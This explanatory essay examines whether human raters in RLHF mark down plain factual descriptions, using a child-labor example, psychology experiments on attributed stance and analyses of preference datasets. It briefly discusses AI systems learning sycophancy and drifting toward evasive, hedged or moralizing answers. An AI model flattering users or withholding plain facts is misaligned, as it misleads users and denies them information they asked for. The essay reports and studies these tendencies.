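# Human raters who penalize accurate descriptions as if they were endorsements

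## What does it mean to penalize a description as an endorsement?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on people's judgments of which answer to a question is better. A model can learn these raters' tastes and mistakes. One suspected mistake is endorsement misreading, in which a rater takes a description of something for approval of it and marks the answer down for that reason. If enough raters do this with answers about unpleasant subjects, training could push models toward vagueness or moralizing when users want plain facts. Nobody appears to have tested this directly on these raters, so the case for and against it rests on indirect evidence and analogies from related research.

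### Four answers to one question

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "Why do some poor families send their children to work?" Here are four possible answers.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Plain | Many poor families cannot cover food and rent on what the adults earn, so a child's wage keeps the household going. School also costs money, and where the schools are bad, parents may expect little return from paying for it. |
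| Condemning | Many poor families cannot cover food and rent on what the adults earn, so a child's wage keeps the household going. School also costs money, and where the schools are bad, parents may expect little return from paying for it. Child labor is wrong, and no child should have to bear the cost of a family's poverty. |
| Softened | Household finances can sometimes play a part, along with considerations to do with schooling. Every family's situation is different, and many complex factors may matter. |
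| Approving | Many poor families cannot cover food and rent on what the adults earn, so a child's wage keeps the household going. School also costs money, and where the schools are bad, parents may expect little return from paying for it. For these families it is a sensible choice, and the work teaches children responsibility. |

The plain and condemning versions are a minimal pair, meaning that they differ in only one feature, here the closing sentence. If a rater is asked which is better and picks the condemning one, that sentence must have decided the choice, unless the rater was guessing. It is much harder to say why the rater preferred the version with that sentence.

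A description states what is, was or probably will be the case, without expressing approval or disapproval. An endorsement expresses or implies approval of the thing described. The plain version contains only description. The approving version has the same first two sentences, and its approval comes entirely from the third.

Attributed stance is the attitude a reader believes the writer holds toward the thing described, whether or not the writer holds it. A rater who reads the plain version and thinks "whoever wrote this is fine with child labor" has attributed approval to a text that expresses none. The term is useful for language models because it refers only to what the reader believes, which leaves open whether a model holds attitudes at all.

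Hedging means weakening a claim with words of doubt or qualification, and it can be justified. The plain version's statement that parents "may expect little return" is a justified hedge, because some parents expect a great deal. The softened version hedges everything, to the point of evasion. Evasion means declining to answer, or answering without the substance the user asked for, and an evasive answer can still look informative. For example, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, includes a bad answer to a question about the story of Tiananmen Square. The answer covers the square's cultural importance and the founding of the People's Republic but leaves out the 1989 massacre.

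Moralizing is adding moral judgment or advice that the user did not ask for. The condemning version moralizes, even though nearly every reader will agree with it. OpenAI likewise labels as judgmental an answer that explains what a jirga is (a council of elders in Afghanistan and Pakistan) and then adds that modern courts should probably replace it. Not every unrequested addition is moralizing. One of OpenAI's approved answers lists average test scores by ethnicity and by parents' education, then notes that socioeconomic status and access to good schools affect the gaps. That note is a factual claim, though it is probably meant to keep readers from inferring an ugly stance from the numbers.

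These distinctions are rarely as clear in ordinary prose as they are in the four versions. *The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) collects German passages containing words with moral associations, such as *fairness* and *guilt*. Annotators with a background in linguistics decided whether each passage used moral values to press a demand or merely mentioned them. One passage attacks a mayor for staying silent on child poverty, while its neutral counterpart mentions child poverty in reporting what some researchers collected. Pairs of annotators agreed fairly well (Cohen's kappa was 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But when three experts reviewed test passages that the first round had labeled neutral, they relabeled 278 of them as moralizing. These readers had a checklist and were not choosing between chatbot answers, so the result applies to preference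 raters only by analogy, but it suggests that the boundary is hard to see even for people who are looking for it.

### From one choice to a trained assistant

Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the training in three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow users' questions. They then collect preference ratings, in which a person judges which of two or more responses to the same prompt is better. They use these ratings to build a reward model, a second model that scores responses. Finally, they use the reward model to score many answers written by the assistant, and adjust the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely.

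In an early Anthropic interface, the rater talks with the model, sees two possible replies and chooses between them. Rating scales may have five points, with a tie in the middle, or eight points and no tie. As Lambert explains, developers commonly reduce even the eight-point answer to a binary signal before they train the reward model, so a slight preference counts the same as a strong one, and the signal leaves out any notes the rater wrote. The signal records only which reply the rater preferred, so a rater can choose the condemning version without thinking it is good or that the plain version is false.

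Developers then fit the reward model to thousands of such choices, adjusting it until it tends to give the chosen answer the higher score. The gap between two scores represents the probability that a rater would prefer one answer to the other. The raters' thoughts aren't in the data, so the reward model can only pick up features of the texts that predict the choices. In the running example, the only such feature is the closing condemnation. If many pairs follow the same pattern, the reward model will score condemning sentences highly in answers to questions that no rater saw, and the assistant will learn to write them.

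Raters' preference for a turn of phrase seems to carry over, to some extent, into reward models. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of contrastive phrasing in research papers on language technology, found that human raters in preference datasets favor answers containing the words *rather than*. Nobody instructed raters to reward the phrase, but all four reward models in the study also scored a sentence higher with its *rather than* clause than without it. The analogy to penalizing descriptions as endorsements is modest, because the effect on the ratings was small, and for sentences from 2019 conference papers only two of the four models clearly preferred the clause to a control.

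Developers like to collect ratings on answers from the model they are training or a closely related one, and two such answers usually differ in length, tone and content all at once, unlike the pair in the running example. Many developers also use AI systems as raters, and Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI judgments behind the latest models is unknown. Some rater biases, such as a liking for long answers, are fairly easy to find and reduce. Others reflect human tendencies that developers would not think to cover in their instructions, such as Lambert's example of sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them at the expense of truth. Endorsement misreading, if it is common, probably belongs with sycophancy, because detecting it requires asking raters what stance they attributed to an answer.

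A student or a caseworker who asks why children work needs the actual reasons. An assistant that has learned to blur them is less useful and less honest, because vague wording suggests doubt where the evidence may be firm. But raters are right to mark down an assistant that passes off advocacy as description. OpenAI tried to allow for both concerns in its 2025 rules. Factual questions should get evidence-based answers, and moral questions should generally get context without a stance. The exception is that the model should clearly call fundamental human rights violations wrong when a user asks, for example, whether slavery should be legal. The running example asks for causes, so on a natural reading the factual rule applies and OpenAI wants the plain version. OpenAI revised the document in October 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two texts and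 judged them philosophically and practically similar.

### Five reasons for the same choice

The rater who picked the condemning version may have misread the plain one. On this account, the rater takes "a child's wage keeps the household going" as a defense of child labor, notices that no criticism follows, and concludes that the writer approves. Careful people also infer a stance from what a text leaves out. OpenAI, for example, writes in its rules that refusing to discuss a polarizing topic "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". If misreading is the problem, the remedy is to help raters distinguish what an answer states from the attitude they infer, for instance by having them record the two separately.

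Annotators can record a response's stance, as they did for *The Company You Keep* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to users who describe their own bad behavior. They sorted responses by the model's attitude toward that behavior, using labels such as refusal, corrective and reinforcing. But the reinforcing label covers any response that "validates, normalizes, or approves". Someone who thinks that explaining child labor normalizes it could in good faith apply that label to a plain explanation. A stance label therefore has to separate normalizing from approving, or annotators will still mark descriptions as endorsements.

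Suppose instead that the rater understands the plain version but likes to see a shared moral view stated. The condemning version then wins because the rater gives it a bonus, even though the plain version gets no penalty. A pairwise choice records only how two answers compare, so a bonus for one looks the same in the data as a penalty for the other. Training raters to read more carefully wouldn't help, because they already understood the plain version. Developers would have to decide whether an assistant should volunteer moral views that most of its users hold, and then instruct raters accordingly.

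Some raters may give low marks because they find child labor distressing to read about. Distress explains a preference for the softened version, which has almost none of the facts, much better than it explains a preference for the condemning version over the plain one. The condemning version contains every distressing fact that the plain one does, so the rater would have to find its final sentence a relief. A developer could respond by letting raters skip subjects they find upsetting, or by asking them to score accuracy alone.

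A rater might also want a condemnation added out of worry about misuse, fearing that an employer will quote the economic reasons to excuse hiring children and hoping that the condemnation will make this harder. This rater need not think that the writer approves of anything. But the added sentence withholds no information from someone with bad intentions. The fear would be more serious with a question about how traffickers recruit children. There it would be sensible to judge harm separately, under an explicit policy about which details to leave out, because adding disapproval would not make a dangerous answer any safer.

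The rater may also be right. The plain version describes child labor entirely from the household's side. It omits the employers who seek out children because they are cheap, and the harm the work can do to children's health and schooling. A rater who finds that selection lopsided has not confused description with approval, even if the user asked only about families' reasons. Every sentence in an answer can be true while the choice of facts favors one side, and OpenAI lists "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" among the ways a model might steer a user. Good reading also often means inferring more than the literal words. In the texts that Becker and colleagues studied, 47% of the moral demands were implicit. One of their examples is the observation that women still earn less than men, even though Germany's constitution guarantees equality. The statement is factually unobjectionable,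 and any competent reader understands it as a demand for equal pay.

If a plain description is slanted because it omits facts, the remedy is to add those facts, since condemnation would not supply them. A developer who assumed that a rater who noticed the slant had misread the description, and trained the rater to ignore such slants, would lose a useful warning and make it easier for slanted answers to pass as neutral.

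All five raters recorded the same preference for the condemning version over the plain one, but that record doesn't show their reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compared the grounds that people and language models gave for ethical judgments. On questions about duties, people often considered whether an excuse was relevant to the duty, while models chose "morally wrong" much more often and "irrelevant" much less. The two groups could reach the same verdict for quite different reasons. The study compared people with models, so applying it to five human raters is an analogy, but raters who make the same choice can also differ in their reasons.

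A binary label can misrepresent a response's stance even when it is designed to measure stance. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) checked a binary measure of whether models endorsed an action in a moral dilemma. Of the 102 responses that the measure counted as endorsements, human coders using five categories put 39 (38.2%) in other categories. In 25 of those 39, the response's reasoning opposed the action. The sample deliberately included extra questions with negated wording, where the errors were concentrated, so 38.2% is not a general error rate. The errors also came from the binary measure, and human coders corrected them. Binary labels in preference data have the same limitation, because they cannot distinguish five kinds of answer.

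Raters may sometimes have no reason for a low score. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of conversations with language models, and found one annotator who had scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. An accurate explanation of the rules of geocaching, a treasure-hunting hobby with no obvious moral content, received both 89 and 15. One low score for a plain description is therefore weak evidence that the rater mistook it for an endorsement, or of anything else. Repeated ratings can show whether a choice is stable. To learn the reason for a stable choice, a researcher would need the same raters to compare other pairs among the four versions and report what attitude they heard in each.

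## Why do people hear approval in a neutral description?

Psychologists have long studied how people infer what a speaker or writer thinks, and several of their experiments resemble the case of the rater and the plain answer about child labor. Participants in these experiments judged researchers, students, politicians and strangers, but not chatbots, so the results apply to preference raters only by analogy. Still, the results make it likely that some readers will hear an attitude in a text that expresses none, and psychologists have proposed competing explanations for this.

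### Explaining a wrong and excusing it

Many people suspect that anyone who explains a wrong is excusing it. Primo Levi, a writer who survived Auschwitz, thought that one must not understand what happened there, "because to understand is almost to justify". In 1993, after two ten-year-old boys murdered a two-year-old, the British prime minister John Major said that society should "condemn a little more and understand a little less". In *Excuse and justification*, Pleasants (2021) compares these remarks with those of scholars who study atrocities and reject this suspicion, such as the historian Christopher Browning, who wrote that "explaining is not excusing".

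*Accounting for Evil and Cruelty* (Miller, Gordon and Buddie, 1999) reports three exploratory studies. Some participants read a social-psychological explanation of harmful behavior, which traced it to the perpetrators' situation, while others read a dispositional explanation, which traced the same behavior to their character. Those who read the situational explanation judged the researcher to be more condoning of the perpetrators.

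The plain version is also a situational explanation and doesn't criticize the parents' character. If the result of Miller and colleagues carries over, some raters will find its writer too lenient. But the study compared two kinds of explanation, and either could have caused the difference. Dispositional explanations often include condemning words for people, such as "cruel" or "sadistic", so their readers may simply have noticed that the researcher disapproved. Someone can also judge one researcher more condoning than another without thinking that either approves of the harm.

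As Pleasants defines the terms, we excuse people when we grant that they did wrong but blame them less because something about their situation made it hard to do otherwise. We justify an act when we hold that it was not wrong. The plain version gives readers grounds for excusing poor parents, so a rater can fairly infer that its writer doesn't blame them much. But the text gives little support for concluding that the writer is fine with child labor, which would treat an excuse as a justification.

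Pleasants allows that one kind of explanation does justify what it explains. In 1945 the sociologists Kingsley Davis and Wilbert Moore explained economic inequality by arguing that no developed society could function without it. Davis later denied that they were justifying inequality. Pleasants finds the denial naive or disingenuous, because to claim that an institution is necessary for a tolerable way of life is also to claim that it is justified. The remark in the plain version that a child's wage "keeps the household going" is close to this kind of explanation. It doesn't imply that societies need child labor, but a reader could take it to mean that these families have no alternative. A writer could avoid the suggestion by saying that the wage adds to the household's income, though that would be less accurate if the family really would go hungry without it.

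### Accurate statements that count against the speaker

People can think badly of a speaker even for a claim about probabilities. In *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others*, Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2018) told 199 online participants that a man and a woman had each performed surgery, and then that person X considered the man more likely to be a doctor. X was statistically right, because about two thirds of American doctors were men and some people who perform surgery are not doctors. Nurses, for example, carry out minor procedures such as cutting out skin cancers. Participants still gave X's statement an average of 2.28 on a seven-point scale that combined fairness, justice, accuracy and intelligence.

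In a later study, participants were also less generous to X after X made the statistical judgment. Each of the 402 participants received 30 cents and could give X any part of it. They gave an average of 4 cents when X had made the statistical judgment, and 65% gave nothing, compared with an average of 10 cents and 31% giving nothing when X had called the man and the woman equally likely to be the doctor. In another experiment, participants gave up their own money to punish someone who had made the statistical judgment.

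Yet people made the same kind of judgment themselves. Cao and colleagues asked 348 participants how likely it was that someone who had spoken to air traffic control during a flight was the pilot. Those who read about a man put the chance at 90% on average, and those who read about a woman put it at 68%. After unrelated trivia questions, the same participants evaluated person X's judgment about the surgeons and marked it down, to 3.29. The researchers estimated that even the harshest critics, who gave X the lowest mark on every scale, had put the chance at 92% for a man and 81% for a woman.

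A claim about who is probably a doctor is a description, but these participants seem to have heard something more in it, perhaps support for treating women as less competent. They may also have marked X down for being wrong, since 93% of the participants in the first study had just answered that the man and the woman were equally likely to be doctors. Their accuracy ratings averaged 2.31, nearly as low as their fairness ratings (2.11). If chatbot raters behave similarly, asking them to score accuracy separately may not keep moral disapproval out of the accuracy score.

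Ratings differed greatly by profession. When X made the same kind of judgment about butchers, firefighters or construction workers, average ratings were only slightly below the midpoint of the scale. Men's share of butchers is similar to their share of doctors, so the underlying statistics can't explain the difference. Cao and colleagues suggest that the reason may be doctors' high status, or stronger norms of gender equality in such professions. By analogy, endorsement misreading would probably occur mostly on subjects where raters expect a moral commitment, so a researcher who looked for it in a broad sample of everyday questions could easily miss it.

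### Attitudes read into assigned essays

An assistant that explains child labor does so because a user asked. Raters might allow for that, as people allow for a lawyer's duty to argue the client's case. Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, measured how much readers adjust their judgment when someone else has assigned the writer's side. They gave 51 psychology students at Duke University an exam answer of about 200 words on Castro's Cuba, supposedly by a student at another university. Some readers saw an exam question that let the writer choose whether to defend or criticize Castro, and others saw one that dictated the side. All then estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for him). The table gives their average estimates.

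| | Essay for Castro | Essay against Castro |
|---|---|---|
| Writer chose the side | 59.6 | 17.4 |
| Exam question set the side | 44.1 | 22.9 |

Readers allowed for the assignment only in part. The gap between the two essays shrank from 42 points to 21, but it would have disappeared if readers had attributed the essay entirely to the exam question. The ten readers of the assigned pro-Castro essay disagreed widely. Some apparently took it as the writer's real view, while others discounted it almost completely. Raters who see the same neutral answer might disagree in the same way.

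The essays for and against Castro took a side and the plain version doesn't, so this part of the experiment concerns advocacy more than description. A second experiment by Jones and Harris is more relevant because it included debate speeches that gave both sides of the argument, even though the team's adviser had told the speaker which side to defend. Readers inferred that the speaker opposed the assigned side, so their interpretation of a balanced text depended on what they thought its writer was supposed to do. Similarly, a rater who believes that an assistant should condemn child labor whenever the subject comes up will read the plain version as reluctance to condemn it, while a rater who believes that the assistant should answer the question will see nothing missing.

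The basic finding about assigned essays has held up in later work. FORRT's *Cultural variation in correspondence bias*, an entry in an online catalog of replications, covers a later study of the same type and lists one successful replication, by the large Many Labs 2 project in 2018. Psychologists still dispute whether the readers were making a mistake. *Reconsidering the 'bias' in 'the correspondence bias'* reviews the classic experiments and argues that the readers' inference looks like an error only if one assumes that situations and dispositions determine behavior completely. In practice, an instruction influences people without fully controlling them. A student who hates Castro may write a feeble defense of him or ask for another topic, so a competent defense is some evidence of sympathy. On this view, the readers' estimates are consistent with unbiased reasoning under uncertainty.

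### What a missing condemnation suggests

Pragmatics is the study of how listeners work out what a speaker means from the speaker's words. Listeners compare those words with others the speaker could have used, and ask what would explain the choice. They can do the same with omissions. If a friend talks at length about a new colleague's punctuality but never mentions the colleague's work, you will probably suspect that the work is poor.

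People can draw an inference that contradicts a sentence's literal meaning. "Girls are just as good as boys at math" states that the two groups are equal, but its grammar makes boys the standard of comparison. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 597 American adults read a short report that girls and boys do equally well at math. One version said that girls did as well as boys, and the other said that boys did as well as girls. Participants then chose which group was naturally more skilled and copied out the part of the report that had influenced them most. Among those who did not copy out the comparison, 77% chose boys when boys were the standard, against 35% when girls were. Among those who did, the figures were 51% and 29%.

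Good readers were more likely to make this inference. Holmes and colleagues separately tested how well participants could infer a journalist's beliefs from the wording of such comparisons, and the wording from the beliefs. Participants who had favored the group used as the standard averaged 80% on this test, and the others averaged 70%. The wording also mattered when the groups were children from Montana and Wyoming, who have no known reputation in math. A rater who hears a stance in a plain description may therefore be a skilled reader, and recruiting raters for their reading ability would not necessarily reduce such inferences.

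People can also notice an implication and reject it. Readers who picked out the comparison did at least as well on the reading test as those who didn't, but the wording swayed them less when it matched a stereotype. Holmes and colleagues think these readers recognized the suggestion and discounted it, though they call their evidence indirect. If so, raters might be able to set aside the stance they attribute to an answer if they learn to notice it.

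Missing condemnation also stands out because condemning is so easy, since many ordinary words describe an act and condemn it at once. In *Evaluative Deflation, Social Expectations, and the Zone of Moral Indifference*, Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024) asked 700 English speakers about a speaker who applies an evaluative word to someone's behavior and then adds, "I mean this in a fully neutral way." Participants rated from 1 to 9 how far the speaker was contradicting herself. For negative words such as *cruel* and *selfish*, the average was well above the midpoint. For positive words such as *honest* and *friendly*, it was 4.90, and the most common answers were 1 and 9. The researchers' explanation is that people expect basic decency from one another, so a positive word may mean only that someone met the standard, while a negative word means that someone fell short and deserves blame.

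A writer who disapproves of child labor can therefore make this clear with a single word, such as *exploitation*. A reader who finds "a child's wage" instead may wonder why the writer didn't use the other word. The experiment didn't test this inference, since participants judged words that were present. But a writer who wants to be neutral has to avoid the negative words because readers will hear them as condemnation, and some readers may then take the avoidance as approval. The split over positive words may also apply to mild phrases like "keeps the household going", which one reader could hear as praise and another as a fact about the family budget.

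Silver and Shaw (2022), in *When and Why "Staying out of It" Backfires*, studied what people infer when someone declines to take a side. In the first of eleven experiments, 301 participants read about a public figure who was asked for an opinion on a contentious issue, such as abortion or Confederate statues, in front of an audience with known views. The figure called the issue complex and declined to take a side. Participants then guessed the figure's real view on a scale from −3 (strongly liberal) to +3 (strongly conservative). The average guess was +1.11 when the audience was liberal and −0.89 when it was conservative, so the same answer made the figure seem to disagree with either audience.

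Participants also trusted a speaker who declined to take a side less than one who openly disagreed with them. In an experiment with 401 people, a businessman considering a run for office either declined to take a side or openly disagreed with his audience. Participants who shared the audience's view rated his trustworthiness at 3.25 out of 7 when he declined and 5.01 when he disagreed. In a separate follow-up, Silver and Shaw found that people who have to state a position find it attractive not to take a side, so speakers may not foresee this distrust. Developers who ask their models for neutral answers could make the same mistake.

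A rater can assume that nearly everyone a chatbot talks to opposes child labor, so the rater might treat silence about its wrongness as hidden approval in much the same way. But the analogy is imperfect because Silver and Shaw's speakers dodged a question about their own opinions, while the user in the running example asked for causes and received them. Participants did not distrust speakers who seemed to hold a genuine middle position or had no reason to manage their image. The inferences were also weaker with real news clips. When a football team's owner avoided a question about players kneeling during the national anthem, the average guesses for the two audiences differed by only 0.28 points, which could be chance.

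People may also penalize neutrality without suspecting a hidden view. *Staying neutral can hurt your reputation, study finds* (Kelly, 2026) describes eleven studies by the behavioral scientist Gabrielle Adams and two colleagues. In one, 600 participants rated the morality of a colleague who supported, opposed or was neutral about more immigration. They rated the neutral colleague as poorly as one who disagreed with them. In another, 605 participants imagined a dinner guest with no position on a proposed drug injection site, and saw the guest as more apathetic and indecisive than guests who took a side.

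*Indifferent or Impartial*, a supplement that appears to belong to the same project, directly measures the stance people attribute to a speaker. Participants read a social media post about affirmative action and estimated the poster's true position on a nine-point scale with 5 as the midpoint. The averages were 3.52 for a poster who opposed it, 5.08 for a neutral poster and 7.28 for one in favor. On average, participants believed the neutral poster was neutral, but they still rated that person as less moral than someone who shared their view. The penalty remained after the researchers controlled for the estimated position. In a similar study, participants rated a neutral politician as more cowardly than one who disagreed with them (4.30 versus 3.42 out of 7).

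This conflicts with Silver and Shaw's account, in which the penalty comes from suspected opposition. The scenarios may explain the difference, because Silver and Shaw told participants what the audience believed, which gave the speaker a motive to hide something. For preference ratings, the second account would mean that a rater can hear no approval in the plain version and still mark it down as cold or spineless. The rater would then be penalizing the lack of condemnation, rather than mistaking the description for an endorsement.

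Some people, by contrast, consider neutral views better than strong ones and prefer people who hold neutral views. *The Preference for Attitude Neutrality* (Vaughan-Johnston, Fowlie and colleagues, 2025) identified such people across several samples with 1,873 participants in total. As raters, they might choose a plain description over a condemning one because the condemning one strikes them as preachy. The overall direction of the bias would then depend partly on which raters a developer hires. It would also depend on the subject, since someone who admires neutrality about immigration may not admire it about child labor.

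### Is the inference a mistake?

Whether a reader should infer anything from a missing condemnation depends on how often approvers and disapprovers leave it out. Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, makes this exact. Take some invented numbers. A reader believes that 10% of the people who write about child labor approve of it, that 90% of approvers include no condemnation, and that 30% of disapprovers include none either. Out of 1,000 writers, 100 approve, and 90 of them write neutral texts. The other 900 disapprove, and 270 of them write neutral texts. Approvers therefore wrote 90 of the 360 neutral texts, or 25%:

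P(approves | no condemnation) = (0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 0.25

On these assumptions the reader is right to become more suspicious, since the chance of approval has risen from 10% to 25%. Now suppose the text comes from an encyclopedia, where 90% of disapprovers also leave out condemnation. Then 90 approvers and 810 disapprovers write neutral texts, and the chance of approval stays at 10% because the omission is equally common in both groups.

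Even at a 25% chance of approval, the writer probably disapproves. A rater who starts with a 10% chance of approval should end up above 50% only if fewer than 10% of disapprovers would leave out condemnation. So a rater who concludes from the plain version that the writer approves of child labor must believe that nearly all disapprovers would have condemned it, or must have already thought badly of the writer.

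Cao and colleagues offer a similar defense of the people who condemned person X. A sexist could say that the man who performed surgery was more likely to be a doctor, but so could a feminist statistician. If participants thought X was more likely to be a sexist than a statistician, they could reasonably think worse of X while making the same kind of estimate themselves. Cao and colleagues leave this explanation for others to test, but it shows that a reader can judge a statement correct and still treat it as evidence about the speaker.

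The starting estimate should probably be lower for an AI assistant. Even if a model can't approve of anything, a rater can estimate how likely it is to be a system that would defend child labor, and 1% seems more sensible than 10% for a commercial assistant. The table compares the two starting estimates under the norms of conversation and of an encyclopedia, still assuming that 90% of approvers leave out condemnation.

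| Starting estimate | Disapprovers who leave condemnation out | Chance of approval given the plain version | Chance of approval given the condemning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% (conversation) | 25% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 90% (encyclopedia) | 10% | 10% |
| 1% | 30% (conversation) | 2.9% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 90% (encyclopedia) | 1% | 1% |

A rater who starts with an estimate of 1% and applies the norms of conversation has very little reason to suspect that the plain version expresses approval. But because the two answers are otherwise identical, the rater may choose between them based on the difference between a 2.9% and a 0.1% chance of approval. A binary signal would record this faint suspicion the same way as outrage. Preference data could then consistently favor condemnation even if hardly any rater took the plain version for an endorsement, with the same effect on training as if they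 all had.

It isn't obvious whether a rater should judge an assistant's answer by the norms of conversation or those of an encyclopedia. An assistant replies to one person in a conversational tone, and an acquaintance who discussed child labor without expressing regret might seem cold. But an assistant also answers factual questions on every subject for millions of people, as an encyclopedia does. OpenAI's published rules treat factual questions roughly as an encyclopedia would. A rater who knows that an assistant follows such rules has no grounds for reading approval into a plain answer. A rater who has never seen them may be reasoning correctly from a false belief about how assistants write, in which case the developer should correct that belief.

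None of these experiments measured which norm people apply to chatbots, although research on perceived slant in AI answers is relevant. The appropriate norm could also change over time. If most answers that raters see contain condemnation, a plain one is unusual, and a rater has more reason to wonder why it doesn't condemn.

### When the concern is the effect on readers

The best defense of these raters is that they may be worried about what readers will conclude from an answer, whatever its writer thinks. There is some evidence for this worry. Miller and colleagues asked some participants to explain acts of harm and others just to form an impression of the perpetrators. Those who had first produced an explanation were more condoning. If explanations make people more lenient, a rater who marks down a bare explanation of child labor may have noticed a real effect.

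Friedrich, Kierniesky and Cardon (1989), in *Drawing Moral Inferences from Descriptive Science*, found that people often draw moral conclusions from facts. Students read descriptive summaries of social science research, then judged statements that drew moral conclusions from the findings. A comparable case would be reading that children's wages raise family income and agreeing that poor families should therefore send their children to work. The students often judged such statements true, especially when the findings pointed the same way as their own attitudes. Those attitudes had more influence when the students were tested again seven weeks later. A rater might reasonably fear that readers already inclined to excuse child labor will remember a neutral description of it as support.

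Neither finding is enough to support the defense. The participants who became more condoning had produced explanations themselves, which probably engages people more than reading two sentences by someone else. Miller and colleagues also described their studies as exploratory. Friedrich and colleagues showed that readers accept moral conclusions that the facts do not support, but a student who already agreed with a conclusion might have accepted it without reading the research.

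Greater leniency may also be the right response. Pleasants rejects the idea that explaining is by definition excusing, but he allows that an explanation can give good reasons to excuse. If parents send a child to work because the family would otherwise go hungry, a reader who learns this can sensibly blame them less. A rater who marks the answer down for that effect is penalizing it for informing people. The effect is harmful if readers go on to conclude that child labor is acceptable, and in that case the rater's concern is worth considering.

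Even then, the condemning version may not be better, because added facts about the harm to children might do more to keep readers from that conclusion. The condemnation might still work, since people do take notice of what others condemn. To find out, a researcher would have to measure readers' own attitudes toward the parents and child labor after they read the plain version, the condemning version or a version with the added facts.

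## Do preference datasets show raters penalizing plain description?

No published study appears to have tested whether preference raters penalize plain descriptions because they mistake them for approval. Researchers have searched several large preference datasets for the features that raters reward, and some of those features involve moral commentary, neutrality or evasion. This evidence is indirect. Raters usually dislike evasive answers, but whether they like moral commentary depends on the dataset and on how researchers measure that preference.

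### Four groups of raters

In PRISM, about 1,400 people from 74 countries talked with 21 language models. They chose to discuss a controversial subject, something connected with their values, or anything they liked, and scored each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Community Alignment's annotators also started conversations about values, but a single model wrote four replies with deliberately different values. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks models by visitors' votes between pairs of answers.

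*COPR* (2023), a paper on training methods, summarizes the two parts of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. In the helpfulness part, crowdworkers asked a model for help and chose the more helpful reply. In the harmlessness part, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one, so the other reply becomes the preferred one in training. A worker could therefore choose a plain description of child labor as the more harmful reply without thinking it endorsed child labor.

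### Finding what raters reward

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses preference data to find which features raters like, whereas most analyses start with a guess, such as long answers, and test it. The paper analyzes seven datasets, including these four, in three steps.

The researchers converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one response's numbers from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to reconstruct this difference from 32 features, of which only about four are active for a typical pair. A feature's value is positive if the first response has more of it and negative if the second does. Ideally, for the plain and condemning versions, a feature for moral judgment would be active and most others would stay at zero.

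In the second step, a language model read five pairs in which a feature was strongly active and described what distinguished the responses. Another model used that description to judge 300 new pairs. Movva and colleagues kept a feature only if these judgments correlated with the feature's values more than chance would explain. About 20 of the 32 features in each dataset passed, but the average correlation was only 0.33, so the descriptions matched the features only loosely.

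The third step estimates how well each feature predicts the raters' choices:

P(first response wins) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and σ converts any number into a probability. α, β and γ are fitted to the data, and β measures how strongly the feature predicts the choice when length is held constant. Controlling for length matters because the condemning version is a sentence longer than the plain one, and a rater could choose it for that reason alone.

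Movva and colleagues report the difference between the first response's win rate when it has more of a feature and its win rate when the second response has more. They shuffled the order of the responses, so an effect of +8 percentage points means that the response with more of the feature wins about 54% of the time and the other wins about 46%. The table lists the features most relevant to plain description, with win rates calculated this way.

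| Dataset | What the answer does | Effect | Wins about | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Gives substantive information about abortion | +11 | 56% | 4% |
| PRISM | Avoids moral or political judgments and controversial topics | +8 | 54% | 12% |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 | 46% | 22% |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 43% | 20% |
| HH-RLHF | Avoids expressing emotions or moral judgments | −5 | 48% | 11% |
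| Chatbot Arena | Uses cautious framing, such as disclaimers and third-person attribution | −21 | 40% | 22% |
| Community Alignment | Gives practical suggestions without recasting the question in ethical or similar terms | +36 | 68% | 24% |
| Community Alignment | Takes an optimistic view and omits social critique | +12 | 56% | 10% |

Some features could predict choices by luck, so Movva and colleagues applied a strict correction for testing many at once. After the correction, 13 of 23 features remained significant in PRISM, 15 of 24 in HH-RLHF, 7 of 22 in Chatbot Arena and 29 of 31 in Community Alignment. The large effects in Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment are secure. The 5-point effect in HH-RLHF deserves the least weight because it is small and concerns a ninth of the pairs.

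### Engagement without a verdict

PRISM's raters wanted models to engage with contentious subjects. They marked down answers that declined to give an opinion or asserted one too firmly, and they favored neutral discussions of religion. Movva and colleagues conclude that these raters like a response with the right amount of balance. A plain description addresses the question without giving a verdict, so on this evidence PRISM's raters should generally like it.

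Another study of PRISM gives similar evidence. In *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*, Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to estimate the probability that each reply showed qualities such as compassion, reasoning and nuance. They combined reasoning and nuance into one measure because the two were correlated, and this measure best predicted high scores. A reply's odds of getting the top score were 2.8 times as high when the measure was 1 as when it was 0, and 4.3 times as high in conversations about controversial subjects. Compassion raised scores only slightly. Because the plain and condemning versions give the same reasons, this result can't show which of them raters would prefer, but it is some reason to expect raters to prefer either one to the softened version.

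Kyrychenko and colleagues also found that people who wanted AI to reflect their own values gave less credit for reasoning and nuance. They might be the most likely to miss that a reply condemns what it describes, though the study didn't test this. In the same study, more toxic replies scored lower on average but were more likely to get the top score, so a developer who keeps only the winner of each comparison could draw the opposite conclusion from one who keeps the scores.

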